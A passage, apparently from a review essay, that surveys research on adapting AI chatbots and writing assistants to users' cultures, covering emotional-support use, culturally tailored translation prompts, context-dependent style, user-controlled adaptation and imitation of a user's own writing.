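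Both mistakes could be serious when people use chatbots for emotional support. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about this use. Between 20% and 59% had tried it, depending on the country. People in English-speaking countries viewed it more positively, but socio-economic status was the strongest predictor of a positive view, and a chatbot that adapted only to nationality would not account for this. The survey covers whether people use and trust chatbots, not whether they want advice tailored to their culture, and someone might turn to a chatbot because it doesn't share their family's expectations.

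A model doesn't have to guess the user's culture when the user has specified the audience. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer and Abidi (2025) had models translate workplace emails from English into Japanese. Some prompts asked only for a translation, others mentioned the recipient's cultural background, and others explained Japanese communication norms. They found that the culturally tailored prompts could improve the translations' fit. This is close to localisation, because the developer adapts one task for a known reader.

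Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* that the right style depends on the situation and the relationship between the speakers, as well as on nationality. An apology that suits an email to a Japanese supervisor may sound cold in a message to a Japanese friend. The team built a test of conversations with raters from different cultures, and leading models struggled with it.

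Developers could also leave the choice to users. Sakai and colleagues consider it an open question whether adaptation should be automatic, which risks stereotyping and can feel like mimicry, or under the user's control, which takes effort. A simpler option is to warn people. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions after seeing an overview of its values. Such a warning might protect a writer's own style, but it doesn't make the suggestions more suitable.

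Agarwal and colleagues propose asking users for samples of their own writing, so that an assistant can imitate the person's style instead of a national one. This would avoid using nationality as a proxy for culture. It would work best for people who still have plenty of text they wrote unaided, because an assistant given mostly emails that began as AI drafts would learn to imitate an earlier assistant.
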